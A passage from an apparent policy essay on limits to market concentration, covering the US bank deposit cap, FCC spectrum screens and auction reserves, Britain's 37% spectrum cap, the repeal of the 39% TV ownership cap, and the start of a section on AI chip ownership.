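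The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted the freeze on June 3, 2025, after Wells Fargo improved its governance and risk management and an outside firm reviewed the changes. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of the 2018 order in March 2026, noting that the bank had taken nearly a decade to fix its problems.

So a regulator can cap a bank's growth for years while the bank continues to operate. But the freeze on Wells Fargo had political advantages that a general limit would lack. It applied to one firm that had mistreated its customers, so few people could object that the government was punishing success. Wells Fargo could also get the freeze lifted without a change in the law.

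### The largest banks' share since 1994

The deposit limit has lasted for 32 years, but the industry has become far more concentrated in that time.

| Date | Bank | Share of national deposits | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1994 | BankAmerica | 3.7% | Starting point |
| 1998 | Bank of America | about 8.1% | Merger of BankAmerica and NationsBank |
| 2004 | Bank of America | 9.9% | Purchase of FleetBoston |
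| June 2007 | Bank of America | 9.0% | Faster growth in other banks' deposits |
| End of 2007 | Bank of America | 10.04% | Purchase of LaSalle, then growth |
| End of 2008 | Bank of America | about 11.9% | Purchases of Countrywide and Merrill Lynch |
| May 2023 | JPMorgan | above 10% | First Republic purchase made under the failing-bank exception |

In 1994 the five largest holders had 12% of national deposits. After the purchases of 2008, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo alone had nearly a third. The limit allowed most of this concentration, because three banks could each reach 10% through acquisitions and together hold 30%.

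The limit made a difference once banks came close to it. Without the limit, Bank of America could have tried to buy another of the largest banks.

Whether the limit helped small banks is less clear. Lynch told the House that the number of commercial banks had fallen by about half since 1994. Part of that decline came from mergers, many of them between banks far too small for the 10% limit to matter. Fewer new banks are also opening. The Congressional Research Service counts around 130 a year from 2000 to 2009 and about six a year since 2010.

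The amount of money one bank can hold has grown much faster than banks' percentage shares of deposits. In June 2008, 10% of national deposits was about $720 billion. Commercial banks alone held $19.5 trillion in February 2026, according to Orrick's *Fed reports strong banking conditions while highlighting recent supervision changes* (2026), so 10% would now be roughly $1.95 trillion. A bank that has kept the same share since 2008 has more than two and a half times as much in deposits, before adjusting for inflation.

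## Spectrum, 2003 to 2026: from a limit to a trigger for review

After the spectrum cap expired in January 2003, the FCC adopted a spectrum screen to decide which deals to examine closely. When it reviewed Cingular's purchase of AT&T Wireless in 2004, it singled out areas where the merged carrier would hold at least 70 of the roughly 200 megahertz available to mobile carriers. The threshold is now 385 megahertz in most of the country. The screen has lasted 22 years, compared with about eight for the cap, probably because it doesn't forbid anything and so gives carriers little reason to fight it.

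### How the screen works

The FCC first decides which spectrum counts. A band must be suitable for mobile service, which means that equipment exists for it, its licences allow mobile use and no other use prevents it. The band must also be available, which means that the FCC is fairly certain it will meet those conditions soon.

The FCC then adds up the spectrum the buyer would hold in each county after the deal. If the buyer would hold about a third of the total or more, the FCC studies that market more closely. When the buyer is also taking over customers, the FCC applies a second test, based on the concentration score that antitrust officials use for bank mergers. Under this test, the FCC flags a market if the deal would raise the score by at least 100 to above 2,800, or by at least 250 to any level.

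In a flagged market, FCC staff look at how strong the buyer's rivals are and whether the buyer could hinder them. The FCC then weighs any likely harm against the benefits, which the applicants have to prove. It can approve the deal, approve it with conditions or send it to a hearing.

Three carriers could divide all the spectrum in most of the country without any of them reaching the trigger. The FCC counts 1,123 megahertz there, so an equal split would give each carrier about 374 megahertz, below the 385 that triggers a review. The 1994 cap left room for at least four carriers. The current screen is therefore poorly suited to detecting when a market goes from four carriers to three, although the FCC can also consider a deal's national effects.

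### How the trigger rose from 70 to 385 megahertz

| Year | Spectrum counted (megahertz) | Trigger (megahertz) | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | about 200 | 70 | First use, in the Cingular merger |
| 2007 | about 280 | 95 | FCC added former television channels near 700 megahertz |
| 2014 | 580.5 | 194 | FCC revised the whole list of bands |
| 2024 | 1,123 | 385 | FCC had added the 600 megahertz, 3.45 gigahertz and 3.7 gigahertz bands, among others |
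| After the 2027 auction | 1,283 | about 430 | FCC will add 160 megahertz near 4 gigahertz |

CommLawBlog's *spectrum hold em fcc updates spectrum holding policies* (2014) gives the 2014 trigger, which applied in most markets. The FCC uses lower figures where some bands aren't available. In Alaska, Hawaii and the US territories, it now counts 743 megahertz of spectrum and starts a closer review at 250 megahertz.

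The FCC can loosen the trigger a good deal just by revising the list of bands. In 2014 it added 151 megahertz from four bands and removed 22.5 megahertz that it no longer thought suitable. The revision raised the trigger by about 43 megahertz for every carrier, including those that owned none of the added spectrum.

The revision may have been technically right, since leaving out a band that carriers can use would overstate each carrier's share of the market. The FCC made the change through ordinary rulemaking, whereas Bank of America could not get Congress to reconsider which deposits counted toward the banking cap.

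### Why frequencies below one gigahertz get a closer look

The screen counts each megahertz of spectrum equally, whether it is in the 600 MHz band or the 3.7 GHz band, though carriers use the two bands for different purposes. Low frequencies travel further and get through walls better, so a carrier needs fewer towers to cover the countryside and can reach customers indoors. More spectrum is available at high frequencies, which makes them useful for carrying a lot of data in busy places. A carrier with only high frequencies could hold a third of all mobile spectrum and still struggle to offer decent rural service.

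By 2014, Verizon and AT&T together held most of the low frequencies. According to the Federal Register, they had more than 90% of the original cellular spectrum and about 72% of the 700 megahertz band. Higher bands were more evenly divided. In the PCS band, for instance, AT&T had 29%, Sprint 28%, T-Mobile 22% and Verizon 16%.

The industry had also become more concentrated since the cap ended. In 2003 the six national carriers had about 79% of subscribers. Ten years later the remaining four had 97%, and Verizon and AT&T alone had 68%.

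The FCC responded by adding a second trigger at about a third of the spectrum below one gigahertz, currently 68 of 204 megahertz. It called this "enhanced factor" review. The FCC looks more closely at a deal that would take the buyer above a third, and a buyer that is already above it has to show that the deal's benefits clearly outweigh its potential harms. A carrier that has 70 megahertz of low frequencies and wants 10 more faces this tougher test even if its total holdings are far below 385 megahertz. Sprint wanted the FCC to divide the higher frequencies into two further groups, but the FCC didn't think the evidence supported this.

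### A reserve for carriers with little low spectrum

The FCC went further for an auction of the 600 megahertz band, which it planned to buy back from television stations and sell to mobile carriers. It expected this to be the last large sale of unused low frequencies for the foreseeable future, so if Verizon and AT&T bought everything, their rivals might not get another chance. The FCC admitted that limiting how much the largest carriers could buy might make it harder for them to serve new customers, but thought letting them buy nearly all of the band would be worse.

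In each area, the FCC reserved up to 30 megahertz for carriers without much low-frequency spectrum. A national carrier could bid for these licences only where it held less than 45 megahertz below one gigahertz, about a third of the total at the time. Smaller carriers could also bid for them, and Verizon and AT&T could compete for the rest. The FCC also limited resale of the band's licences for six years to prevent small carriers from buying reserved licences and immediately selling them to large ones.

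The auction ended in 2017. T-Mobile spent the most, about $8 billion on reserved and unreserved licences. The satellite television company Dish Network was second with about $6.2 billion, and Verizon bought nothing.

The results were mixed. T-Mobile, which had been short of low frequencies, built a national network with them. By the end of 2025 it had 142 million customers, more than AT&T, though many of these came from its merger with Sprint. Dish did much less with its licences, and in 2025, after the resale limits had expired, its parent company agreed to sell them to AT&T.

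A reserve can give a smaller carrier the spectrum it needs to compete, but the carrier still needs money and customers. The 2017 auction also doesn't show what T-Mobile would have bought without a reserve. T-Mobile was willing to spend a lot and Verizon stayed out, so T-Mobile might have done well anyway.

### The end of the fourth national network

The merger of T-Mobile and Sprint reduced the number of national carriers from four to three, and Dish was supposed to replace Sprint as the fourth. Dish bought Sprint's Boost Mobile brand and promised to become a "nationwide facilities-based competitor", meaning one with its own network. Dish later merged with EchoStar.

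The plan went badly. Dish had 9.4 million mobile subscribers in 2020, but EchoStar had about 7 million at the end of 2024, or 1.2% of US mobile connections. In May 2025, only 1.3 million of its customers were on its own network, and the rest used AT&T's or T-Mobile's. The Justice Department had also required T-Mobile to offer spectrum in the 800 megahertz band for sale as a condition of the Sprint merger. Dish let its option to buy that spectrum expire in April 2024, according to the FCC's *Applications of T-Mobile USA, Inc. and Grain Management, LLC* (2026). Grain, an investment firm, acquired it instead.

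EchoStar missed several interest payments in May and June 2025, and The Wall Street Journal reported that it was considering bankruptcy. In August it agreed to sell AT&T all its 600 megahertz and 3.45 gigahertz licences for about $23 billion. The licences covered about 99% of Americans and would give AT&T 10 to 40 megahertz of the lower band and up to 40 of the higher one, depending on the area. EchoStar would keep Boost's customers and the core systems that manage their accounts and traffic, but would use AT&T's radio network. It also arranged to sell other licences to SpaceX.

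The deal set off both of the FCC's spectrum triggers. It exceeded the total-spectrum trigger in only ten markets, which contained less than 1% of the population. It exceeded the low-frequency trigger in 354 markets, where AT&T would hold an average of about 37% of the low frequencies after the deal. AT&T already held more than a third in 29 of those markets, so the tougher test applied there.

The FCC found little danger to competition in any of them. T-Mobile and Verizon both had plenty of spectrum, and both had substantial 4G coverage in 349 markets. In 317 markets, both also had a significant share of customers. The FCC also approved the deal in the other 37 markets, where it couldn't point to two strong rivals by this measure, though in five of these it had no usable market-share data.

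### Objections to the sale

The Rural Wireless Association and two advocacy groups, Public Knowledge and the Open Technology Institute, objected that the country would lose its potential fourth national network and that the three large carriers would control even more spectrum. T-Mobile also asked the FCC to deny the deal or attach conditions, but mainly because it thought AT&T was getting too much time to start using the 600 megahertz licences.

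The FCC replied that EchoStar had never been a significant competitor and that most of its customers already used other carriers' networks. It expected Boost to improve because paying AT&T would cost it less than running its own network. It also said the number of mobile providers would stay the same.

This is true only if Boost counts as a provider in the same way as a carrier with its own radio network. Boost can still undercut AT&T on price and has the right to use AT&T's network until the end of 2035, but it will depend on one of its main competitors for much of its service. With a separate network, Boost could have competed on coverage and capacity too, and other resellers could have used that network to bargain for better terms.

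The concern about the next entrant is harder to dismiss, because anyone who wants to build a fourth network will now find less spectrum for sale. The FCC called the objectors' worries about concentration "generalized" and said it looks at the facts and markets in each deal. It also refused to make AT&T pass some licences on to rural carriers, partly because it thought such a new remedy belonged in a general rulemaking. An agency that reviews deals one at a time can approve a long series of defensible deals without ever deciding whether three national carriers are enough.

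Still, blocking this sale probably wouldn't have produced a fourth network. EchoStar was short of money and had been losing customers for years. Even Public Knowledge and the Open Technology Institute accepted that it was better for AT&T to get the spectrum so that it could match T-Mobile and Verizon.

The FCC also had good evidence of a benefit. EchoStar's 3.45 gigahertz spectrum had been idle, and AT&T could start using it by adjusting its existing radios remotely. AT&T leased the spectrum while the FCC was considering the sale and was soon using it at nearly 23,000 sites. The companies reported that mobile download speeds rose by up to 80%.

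### What the FCC got in return

The FCC attached two large conditions. AT&T had offered to bring 600 megahertz service to 40% of the people in each licence area within five years. The FCC accepted this as an interim target but required 75% within ten years. AT&T will lose its licence for any area where it misses the final deadline.

The FCC's other condition, which was unrelated to spectrum concentration, required EchoStar to put $2.4 billion into a fund for claims that it owed money for work on the network it was now abandoning. Tower owners and builders had complained that EchoStar was refusing to pay them. EchoStar had said that it had already settled with hundreds of them and argued that the FCC had no power to make it set money aside.

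This seems fair to the suppliers, since EchoStar had built the network partly to meet the FCC's own licence conditions. It also shows how much bargaining power case-by-case review gives a regulator, because a company waiting for approval of a $23 billion sale cannot easily refuse.

### A temporary limit that ran out

AT&T also faced an actual cap. When the FCC auctioned the 3.45 gigahertz band, it barred any carrier from holding more than 40 of the band's 100 megahertz in one area until four years after the auction closed. AT&T asked for a waiver in September 2025, but the limit expired on January 4, 2026, four months before the FCC decided the case, so the FCC dismissed the request as moot. AT&T could now hold all 100 megahertz in at least one area.

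AT&T had started using EchoStar's frequencies by November 2025, while the limit was still in force. The limit applied to the licences a carrier held, and AT&T was leasing the frequencies from EchoStar, which still held the licences.

With an expiry date, the FCC could give several carriers a chance to get started in a new band without having to defend the limit forever, and nobody had to campaign for its repeal. The drawback is that a buyer can wait for the limit to expire. If the FCC had acted on the AT&T deal in December, it would have had to decide whether the limit still served a purpose.

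### No limit for the next auction

The FCC's next big auction will offer 160 megahertz in the upper C-band, between 3.98 and 4.14 gigahertz. Bidding starts on April 27, 2027, according to Telecompaper's *FCC confirms final timetable for Upper-C band spectrum auction*. Neenan (2026) described it in *FCC Sets Upper C-band Auction Schedule* as the first auction of new mobile spectrum since 2022.

Public Knowledge, the Open Technology Institute and a trade group for wireless internet providers wanted a limit on how much of the band one bidder could win. They pointed to the limits in the 3.45 gigahertz auction and an earlier one. AT&T, Verizon and the Competitive Carriers Association opposed a limit. The association argued that limits could discourage bidders and reduce revenue.

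In July 2026 the FCC decided not to set a bidding limit for the auction. It said it would limit bidding only in response to a specific threat to competition, which the limit's supporters hadn't shown. It will instead review the winners' holdings after the auction, when it knows the results. In 1999 the FCC had defended its cap partly by arguing that it gave bidders certainty in advance. It now thinks reviewing winners afterward gives bidders enough certainty.

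The FCC will add the 160 megahertz to the screen once the auction closes, which will raise the trigger to about 430 megahertz. A carrier that now has 265 megahertz in an area, a little under a quarter of the total, could therefore buy the entire band there and stay below the trigger, though the FCC could still examine the purchase.

Limiting what large carriers can buy does not always reduce auction revenue. Suppose the FCC is selling two identical licences and four carriers want one each. The two large carriers would pay up to $150 million and $90 million, and the two small ones up to $60 million and $40 million. In an open auction, the price rises until only two bidders are left. The large carriers win at $60 million each, and the government gets $120 million. If the FCC reserves one licence for the small carriers, the large ones compete for the other and bid its price up to $90 million.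 The reserved licence sells for $40 million, so the government gets $130 million.

The result changes if the largest carrier wants both licences and values each at $150 million. In an open auction it has to pay $90 million for each to outbid the other large carrier, so the government gets $180 million. A reserve would again bring in only $130 million. So a reserve can raise or lower revenue, and it costs the government most when one carrier would otherwise buy everything, which is also when the case for protecting competition is strongest.

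The public has interests besides auction revenue. A carrier may bid more because it expects to face less competition and charge its customers more. Those customers then pay for some of the government's extra revenue through higher phone bills.

### Britain's 37% cap

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, took a firmer approach to its auctions. Before a sale in 2018, it ruled that no operator could end up with more than 340 megahertz, or 37% of the mobile spectrum it expected to be usable by 2020. Ofcom worried that a very uneven division of spectrum would weaken competition among the four national networks, but it also wanted the largest holder, BT, which owned the EE network, to be able to buy some of the spectrum on sale. BT already had 255 megahertz, so it could buy up to 85 more.

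Operators challenged the cap for opposite reasons. Three, the smallest network, wanted a tighter limit of 30%, which would have let BT add only about 20 megahertz. BT thought the overall cap was unjustified. Both went to court and lost in December 2017, and Three lost again on appeal the following February. The dispute delayed the auction by several months, but the cap stayed in place.

Ofcom used the 37% cap again for its auction in March 2021. Because the total amount of spectrum had grown, BT could buy up to 120 megahertz, and it bought 80. Vodafone could have bought 190 and took 40, while Three could have bought 185 and took 20. No operator came close to its limit, so the cap may have made no difference to the result. But it may have discouraged BT from trying for more, and the final figures don't show whether it did.

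Ofcom could keep the percentage and recalculate the megahertz for each sale, so the cap didn't become tighter as new bands arrived. But the cap covered only what operators bought at auction. When Vodafone and Three decided to merge, the competition authority judged the deal on its facts. It approved the merger in December 2024 on condition that the companies invest in their network. They also agreed to sell some of their spectrum to the owner of O2. The merger went through in 2025, leaving Britain with three national networks.

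## Broadcasting, 2004 to 2026: discounts, partner companies, waiver and repeal

The television limit stayed at 39% for 22 years after Congress set it, but it came to restrict owners much less. Broadcasters used the UHF discount and contracts with partner companies to reach far more than 39% of households. In March 2026 FCC staff waived the limit for Nexstar, the largest station group, and in August the commissioners voted to abolish it.

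### The UHF discount after digital television

The UHF discount existed because analogue UHF signals were weak. That reason disappeared on June 13, 2009, when full-power stations finished switching to digital broadcasting. The FCC has since found that UHF channels carry digital signals as well as VHF channels do, and possibly better, but it kept the discount.

A firm could own VHF stations in markets that contain 20% of the country's television households, and UHF stations in other markets that contain 38%. It would reach 58% of households. The FCC would count all of the first group and half of the second, so the firm's official reach would be 20 + 19 = 39%, which is within the cap. If the firm swapped a VHF station for a UHF station in a market of the same size, it would have room to buy more. The discount now rewarded owners for holding UHF stations, which were no longer at a disadvantage.

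No law required the FCC to fix this. Congress had exempted the 39% cap from periodic review, and in 2004 the Third Circuit decided that the exemption covered the discount too, because changing the discount would change the cap. The court left the FCC free to reconsider the discount in a separate proceeding, but the FCC didn't remove it until August 2016, seven years after the digital switch. Without the discount, the firm in the example would have been 19 percentage points over the cap. Trinity, ION and Univision, which would also have been over the cap, asked the FCC to let them keep their existing stations.

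The change lasted eight months. Ajit Pai, a Republican commissioner who had voted against it, became FCC chairman in January 2017, and in April the FCC restored the discount. In the same order, the FCC accepted that UHF signals were no longer inferior, but it argued that the discount and the cap worked together, so it should not remove one without deciding whether the other still served the public.

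This was a reasonable point, since ending the discount had cut a UHF owner's maximum reach from 78% of households to 39%. But the FCC could have studied the cap without first restoring the discount. Instead, it restored a rule that had lost its technical basis, then took until 2026 to finish the study. Opponents sued, but the D.C. Circuit dismissed their case in 2018 because they had not shown standing, and no court ruled on whether the discount still made sense.

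### How Sinclair lost Tribune

In May 2017, a few weeks after the discount returned, the station group Sinclair agreed to buy Tribune Media for about $3.9 billion. The merged company would have reached around 70% of households, which exceeded the cap even with the discount, so Sinclair proposed to sell some stations.

Some of the buyers had close ties to Sinclair. The planned buyer of WGN, a large Chicago station, was a business associate of Sinclair's chairman and had no experience in broadcasting. Sinclair would have kept running much of the station under contract, with an option to buy it back. In July 2018 the FCC questioned whether this was a genuine sale and whether Sinclair had been candid about it. The commissioners sent the merger to an administrative law judge for a hearing, which could have taken many months. Tribune pulled out in August, and Nexstar bought Tribune the following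 year.

The cap therefore indirectly helped to stop the merger. It forced Sinclair to find buyers, and because of the buyers it chose, Sinclair lost the support of the FCC chairman, who had just made the deal easier.

### Nexstar, Mission and WPIX

Nexstar had a more durable arrangement with a partner company, Mission Broadcasting, which holds the licences for a few dozen stations. Nexstar supplies these stations with staff, equipment and often news under shared services agreements, and sells their advertising under joint sales agreements. It has also guaranteed Mission's bank loans and held options to buy its stations. Mission keeps formal responsibility for programmes, finances and staff, the main things the FCC considers when deciding who controls a station.

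In 2014 the FCC extended its 2003 radio rule on joint sales agreements to television, so that selling more than 15% of another local station's advertising time counted as owning it. A court struck down the rule in 2016 on procedural grounds, and the FCC readopted it that August. The agency repealed it in 2017 under new leadership, in an order published as the FCC's *2014 Quadrennial Regulatory Review* (2018). The Third Circuit then struck down the repeal, and Radio Online's *FCC Order Reinstates 2016 Quadrennial Media Ownership Rules* reported the rule's return. In 2021 the Supreme Court reversed the Third Circuit, and FCC staff reinstated the repeal.

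Throughout, the rule mattered mostly for local ownership limits, because it applied only where the firm selling the advertising already had a station in the market. A second station there would not have added to the firm's national reach. To get around the national cap, a broadcaster needs a partner in a market where it has no station.

Nexstar was in that position in New York, the country's largest television market. It had to sell its station there, WPIX, in 2019 to stay under the cap when it bought Tribune. The buyer, Scripps, gave Nexstar an option to buy the station back. Nexstar passed the option to Mission, which bought WPIX at the end of 2020 and let Nexstar run it.

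In March 2024 the FCC concluded that Nexstar really controlled WPIX and had therefore exceeded the national limit. It proposed fines of about $1.2 million for Nexstar and $600,000 for Mission, and gave them a year to comply. Mission could sell the station to an unrelated buyer, or Nexstar could buy it and sell enough other stations to get under the limit. Both companies denied breaking the rules.

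These fines are small compared with the value of a New York station, so the order to give up control was the more serious penalty. The case also shows that applying a fixed numerical cap still requires case-by-case judgement. The FCC had to study contracts and daily operations to decide whether WPIX counted towards Nexstar's total, more than three years after it had approved Mission's purchase of the station.

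### Nexstar's purchase of Tegna

Nexstar agreed in August 2025 to buy Tegna for $6.2 billion, which would let it reach about 80% of households. The UHF discount could at most halve that to about 40% for purposes of the cap, still above the 39% limit, so Nexstar needed a waiver or a new rule.

The FCC's Media Bureau approved the deal on March 19, 2026. Antenna (2026), a trade newsletter, reports that the Bureau waived both the national cap and local ownership limits, and that the sale included 64 full-power stations. The Bureau decided that the merger's benefits, together with Nexstar's promises, justified the waivers. It expected a larger Nexstar to bargain on more equal terms with the ABC, CBS, Fox and NBC networks.

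A group of states and the satellite company DirecTV challenged the merger under antitrust law in a federal court in California. Techdirt's *Court Blocks Republican Push To (Further) Dominate And Destroy Local Broadcast News* (2026), which is openly hostile to the deal, reported on April 10 that a court had halted the merger. On April 17 the judge issued a preliminary injunction, an order that holds until the court decides the case.

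The judge focused on local markets and on the fees that cable and satellite companies pay to carry stations affiliated with the big networks. A firm that owns two such stations in one city can threaten to withdraw both at once. Two station groups with no markets in common could merge and reach 80% of households without gaining that leverage in any city, so the antitrust case is not a substitute for a national cap.

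Opponents had less success against the waiver itself. On July 9 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FCC's approval, partly because the California injunction was already preventing the harm they feared. It also dismissed their appeals. The Media Bureau had granted the waiver, so opponents first had to ask the commissioners to review it, and the commissioners had not answered. The court didn't think a three-month delay was long enough to justify ordering them to act. An agency can therefore let its staff waive a cap and, at least temporarily, keep the waiver out of court by not reviewing it.

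In July, Nexstar asked an appeals court to narrow the nationwide injunction. A company spokesperson called the lawsuit "rooted in an outdated view of the media space" (Patton, 2026, *Nexstar Urges Appeals Court to Narrow Nationwide TEGNA Merger Injunction*). On August 6, a judge ruled that Nexstar had violated the injunction through appointments to Tegna's board (Bastidas, 2026, *Judge Says Nexstar Violated Tegna Merger Preliminary Injunction With Board Appointments*).

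The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, heard Nexstar's appeal on November 17 (Jacobson 2026, *Ninth Circuit Considers Nexstar/TEGNA Merger Appeal*). The trial is due to begin in early July 2027 (Law360, *Nexstar-Tegna Merger Challenge Gets July 2027 Trial Date*).

The 39% cap was in force throughout these events and did not stop the merger, while antitrust law, which has no fixed limit on national reach, at least delayed it. This was because only the FCC, which favoured the deal, could enforce the cap, whereas state officials and a competitor's customer could bring an antitrust case without the FCC's permission.

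### The vote to repeal

On the same day as the ruling on Tegna's board, the commissioners voted 2 to 1 to repeal the national cap, with Carr and Olivia Trusty in favour and Gomez against (FCC, 2026). The FCC released the order's text on October 1 and published it in the Federal Register on November 12, which set its effective date as January 11, 2027.

From then on, the FCC will review a deal that takes a firm above 39% like any other, and the firm won't have to show the special circumstances that a waiver requires. The FCC cited the spectrum screen as proof that flexible review works, but it did not create a similar trigger for television, so no level of national reach will automatically lead to closer review.

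By then the cap had lost most of its defenders within the industry. In 2002 the National Association of Broadcasters and the networks' affiliates had gone to court to protect it. In 2018 the affiliates still wanted a strict limit on the networks, and proposed removing the UHF discount for network-owned stations while letting every other owner count only half the households in each market. By 2025 they had dropped this idea. The broadcasters' association, affiliates of all four networks, Nexstar, Sinclair and several network-owned groups supported repeal.

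The affiliates probably changed sides because many of them now belonged to large groups that wanted to expand, while the networks were well below the limit. In banking, rivals with room to grow had helped defend the 10% limit against Bank of America. A cap can lose that kind of support when the companies that benefited from it reach the limit themselves.

The TV cap's remaining defenders included unions, advocacy groups, the conservative news channel Newsmax, and cable and satellite companies that pay to carry stations' signals. The FCC also plans to vote on radio ownership limits on December 17, according to *TV Cap Lawsuits Offer Radio a Legal Preview* (Jacobson, 2026).

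### Would bigger station groups compete with technology companies?

Broadcasters argue that the cap stops them from competing with companies such as Google, Amazon and Netflix, which can reach every household. Broadcasting has declined, and in June 2025 it accounted for 18.5% of television viewing, compared with 46% for streaming and 23.4% for cable. The broadcasters' association calculated that stations' advertising revenue, including digital, fell by 42.9% between 2000 and 2024 after adjusting for inflation.

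Opponents reply that station groups are healthier than they tell regulators. Nexstar's chief executive told investors in 2024 about the company's "record-breaking" financial performance. Fees from cable and satellite companies have replaced some of the lost advertising revenue, rising from $6.4 billion in 2015 to $15.1 billion in 2023 even though those companies were losing subscribers. Opponents also point out that technology companies don't produce local news, so a station that buys another isn't matching anything they do.

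The FCC said it did not need to settle this dispute because the industry's long decline was clear. But a declining industry may gain little from mergers. In February 2026 the five largest station owners on the FCC's list had a combined market value of about $11 billion, so even a merger of all five would have created a company that was tiny compared with Google.

Mergers would probably help stations more in bargaining with the networks, whose parent companies were worth $344 billion. A group with affiliates in a hundred cities can threaten to do more damage than a group with affiliates in ten. The networks used to pay affiliates to carry their programmes. Now affiliates pay the networks, on average about half of what they earn from cable and satellite companies. Streaming has also made the networks less dependent on any one affiliate.

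The FCC kept a cap in 2003 because affiliates needed enough independence to replace a network programme with something local. In 2001 affiliates replaced an average of 9.5 hours of prime-time network programming, compared with 6.8 hours at stations the networks owned. The FCC now thinks the cap weakens affiliates by keeping them small. This is a good argument for letting affiliates grow, but not for also removing the limit on networks. The affiliates' own 2018 proposal would have treated affiliates and networks differently.

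Greater bargaining power could also raise prices for viewers. An economist working for DirecTV examined its payments from January 2023 to December 2024 and found that larger station groups charged it more for stations affiliated with the big networks. An economist working for the broadcasters replied that the study ignored differences between large and small markets and did not show that size caused the higher fees. The FCC found the evidence too mixed to justify a cap. If it had required proof that mergers would not raise fees, the same evidence would have counted against repeal.

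### What consolidation did to local news

Both sides say they want to protect local news. *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026) opens its case for repeal by quoting A.G. Sulzberger of The New York Times on the value of independent reporters in every community. Researchers have found some evidence on whether larger owners produce more local reporting.

In *Local News and National Politics* (2019), the political scientists Gregory Martin and Josh McCrain studied Sinclair's 2017 purchase of stations from Bonten Media. They used transcripts from more than 700 stations to measure how much time each newscast gave to local and national politics. They compared the change at the stations Sinclair bought with the change at other stations in the same markets. This comparison helps separate the effect of the purchase from that of events such as elections or storms, which may change the news that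 month but affect every station in the city.

After the purchase, the Sinclair stations increased their coverage of national politics by roughly a quarter of the average level, largely in place of local politics. Their coverage also moved to the right, and they lost a small share of viewers compared with their rivals. This loss suggests that Sinclair was not simply giving local audiences what they wanted. However, the study covers one buyer over a short period, and Sinclair is unusual in that it has required its stations to broadcast segments from headquarters and has given anchors in different cities the same script.

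Martin and McCrain later worked with Nicola Mastrorocco and Arianna Ornaghi on a broader study, *Media Consolidation* (2024). Coverage of local events and politics again fell by about 10% at stations that Sinclair bought, but it rose by about the same amount at those Nexstar bought and hardly changed at those Gray bought.

This is the best evidence for the FCC's side, because it shows that the effect of a merger depends on the buyer. A 39% cap applies equally to Sinclair and Nexstar. But to take the difference between them into account, the FCC would have to approve or refuse owners partly according to the news they broadcast, which it doesn't have to do under a fixed cap.

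According to the broadcasters' association, the number of groups across the industry that owned stations with local news fell from 140 to 62 between November 2011 and November 2023, while hours of local news rose by 49.7%. Part of this increase came from more stations airing news, up from 939 to 1,139, but hours per station also rose by about 23%. Without a comparison group, these figures can't show that mergers caused the growth. Stations might have added newscasts anyway, since local news is one of the few things a streaming service doesn't offer.

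Hours are also an imperfect measure of reporting. Danilo Yanich and Benjamin Bagozzi of the University of Delaware found in *Reusing the News* (2025) that stations under common ownership or control often duplicate one another's stories. If two stations broadcast the same report, both broadcasts count toward the total hours, but viewers learn nothing more from the second.

Some purchases did add local news. Scripps told the FCC that neither KUPX in Salt Lake City nor KMCC in Las Vegas had any when it bought them in 2021. They now broadcast 25 and 21.5 hours of it a week, respectively. Scripps chose these examples to support its case, but they are plausible, because a station without a newsroom can share one with a sister station nearby. However, Scripps made both purchases while the national cap was in force, so they don't establish that it needed a higher cap to add news.

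### Who has the power to change the 39%?

The legal dispute depends on the meaning of the 2004 act, in which Congress told the FCC to "modify its rules". The FCC and its opponents read each of the act's provisions on the limit differently.

| What the 2004 act says | FCC's reading | Opponents' reading |
|---|---|---|
| The FCC must set its limit at 39% | Congress changed an agency rule, which the agency can change again | Congress fixed the number, and a general power to make rules cannot override it |
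| Periodic review does not cover the limit | The FCC doesn't have to review the limit on a schedule, but it may | Congress wanted the FCC to leave the limit alone |
| The FCC may not forbear from applying the limit | Declining to enforce a rule differs from repealing it | The ban would be pointless if the FCC could repeal the limit |
| Owners over the limit have two years to comply, unless population growth took them over | This is a grace period for whatever limit is in force | Congress specified when an owner may stay above 39% |

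The wording of the 2004 law is the strongest part of the FCC's case. The D.C. Circuit had ruled in 2002 that similar language in the 1996 Act made 35% only a starting point, yet Congress used such language again. Congress had also considered bills that would have written a 35% cap directly into the Communications Act, but did not pass them.

Congress also knew how to stop the FCC from changing a rule. In 2000 it told the agency to change its rules for low-power radio and barred it from weakening those changes without a new act of Congress. The 2004 act contains no such ban. The FCC adds that it has claimed the power to change the television cap since 2013, under chairs from both parties.

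But the FCC's reading makes the 2004 compromise look rather strange, because under it the agency could have started work on raising the limit again the day after Congress stopped it from going to 45%. The FCC replies that it would have needed time to invite comments and justify the change. It also admits that several members of Congress thought they were making 39% permanent, but argues that courts must follow what Congress enacted. The FCC says the meaning of the ban on forbearance is unclear because that power never applied to broadcasters, but judges are usually reluctant to accept that Congress wrote a provision with no effect.

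The wording therefore supports the FCC's position, although the history supports its opponents'. Since 2024 the Supreme Court has required judges to interpret statutes without deferring to agencies. Judges may still give weight to a view that an agency has held consistently, which helps the FCC.

The American Television Alliance (2025), which represents cable and satellite companies, argued before the vote that the FCC had no authority to repeal, revise or waive the 39% limit. It and NCTA, the cable industry's trade association, have now challenged the repeal in the D.C. Circuit, according to Jacobson. Unions and advocacy groups led by Free Press filed their own challenge in the Ninth Circuit in late November and asked it to suspend the repeal while the case continues. They argued that mergers could do irreparable harm before a court decides (Butts, 2026, *Coalition Asks Appeals Court to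 Block FCC's Repeal of TV Ownership Rule*), and newsrooms are hard to separate once their owner has combined them.

The choice of court could matter because the D.C. Circuit has to take account of its own 2002 rulings, which help the FCC, while the Ninth Circuit is free to disagree with them. If the FCC wins, a future commission could use the same power to bring back a cap at any level it can justify. If its opponents win, the limit will stay at 39% until Congress changes it, even if a future commission thinks it should be lower.

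## AI compute, 2023 to 2026: proposed limits on single companies

No US law limits how much AI compute one company may own. Some people who want a limit would apply it to the chips a company owns. Others would apply it to the compute used to train a single AI model or to research more capable ones. The choice matters because some leading AI developers own hardly any of the chips they use.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

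The research group Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. Google had the equivalent of about 5 million, according to Epoch AI, and most of its capacity came from chips it designs itself.

| Owner | Chips owned, end of 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% |
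| Amazon | about 2.5 million | 12–13% |
| Meta | about 2.25 million | 11% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% |

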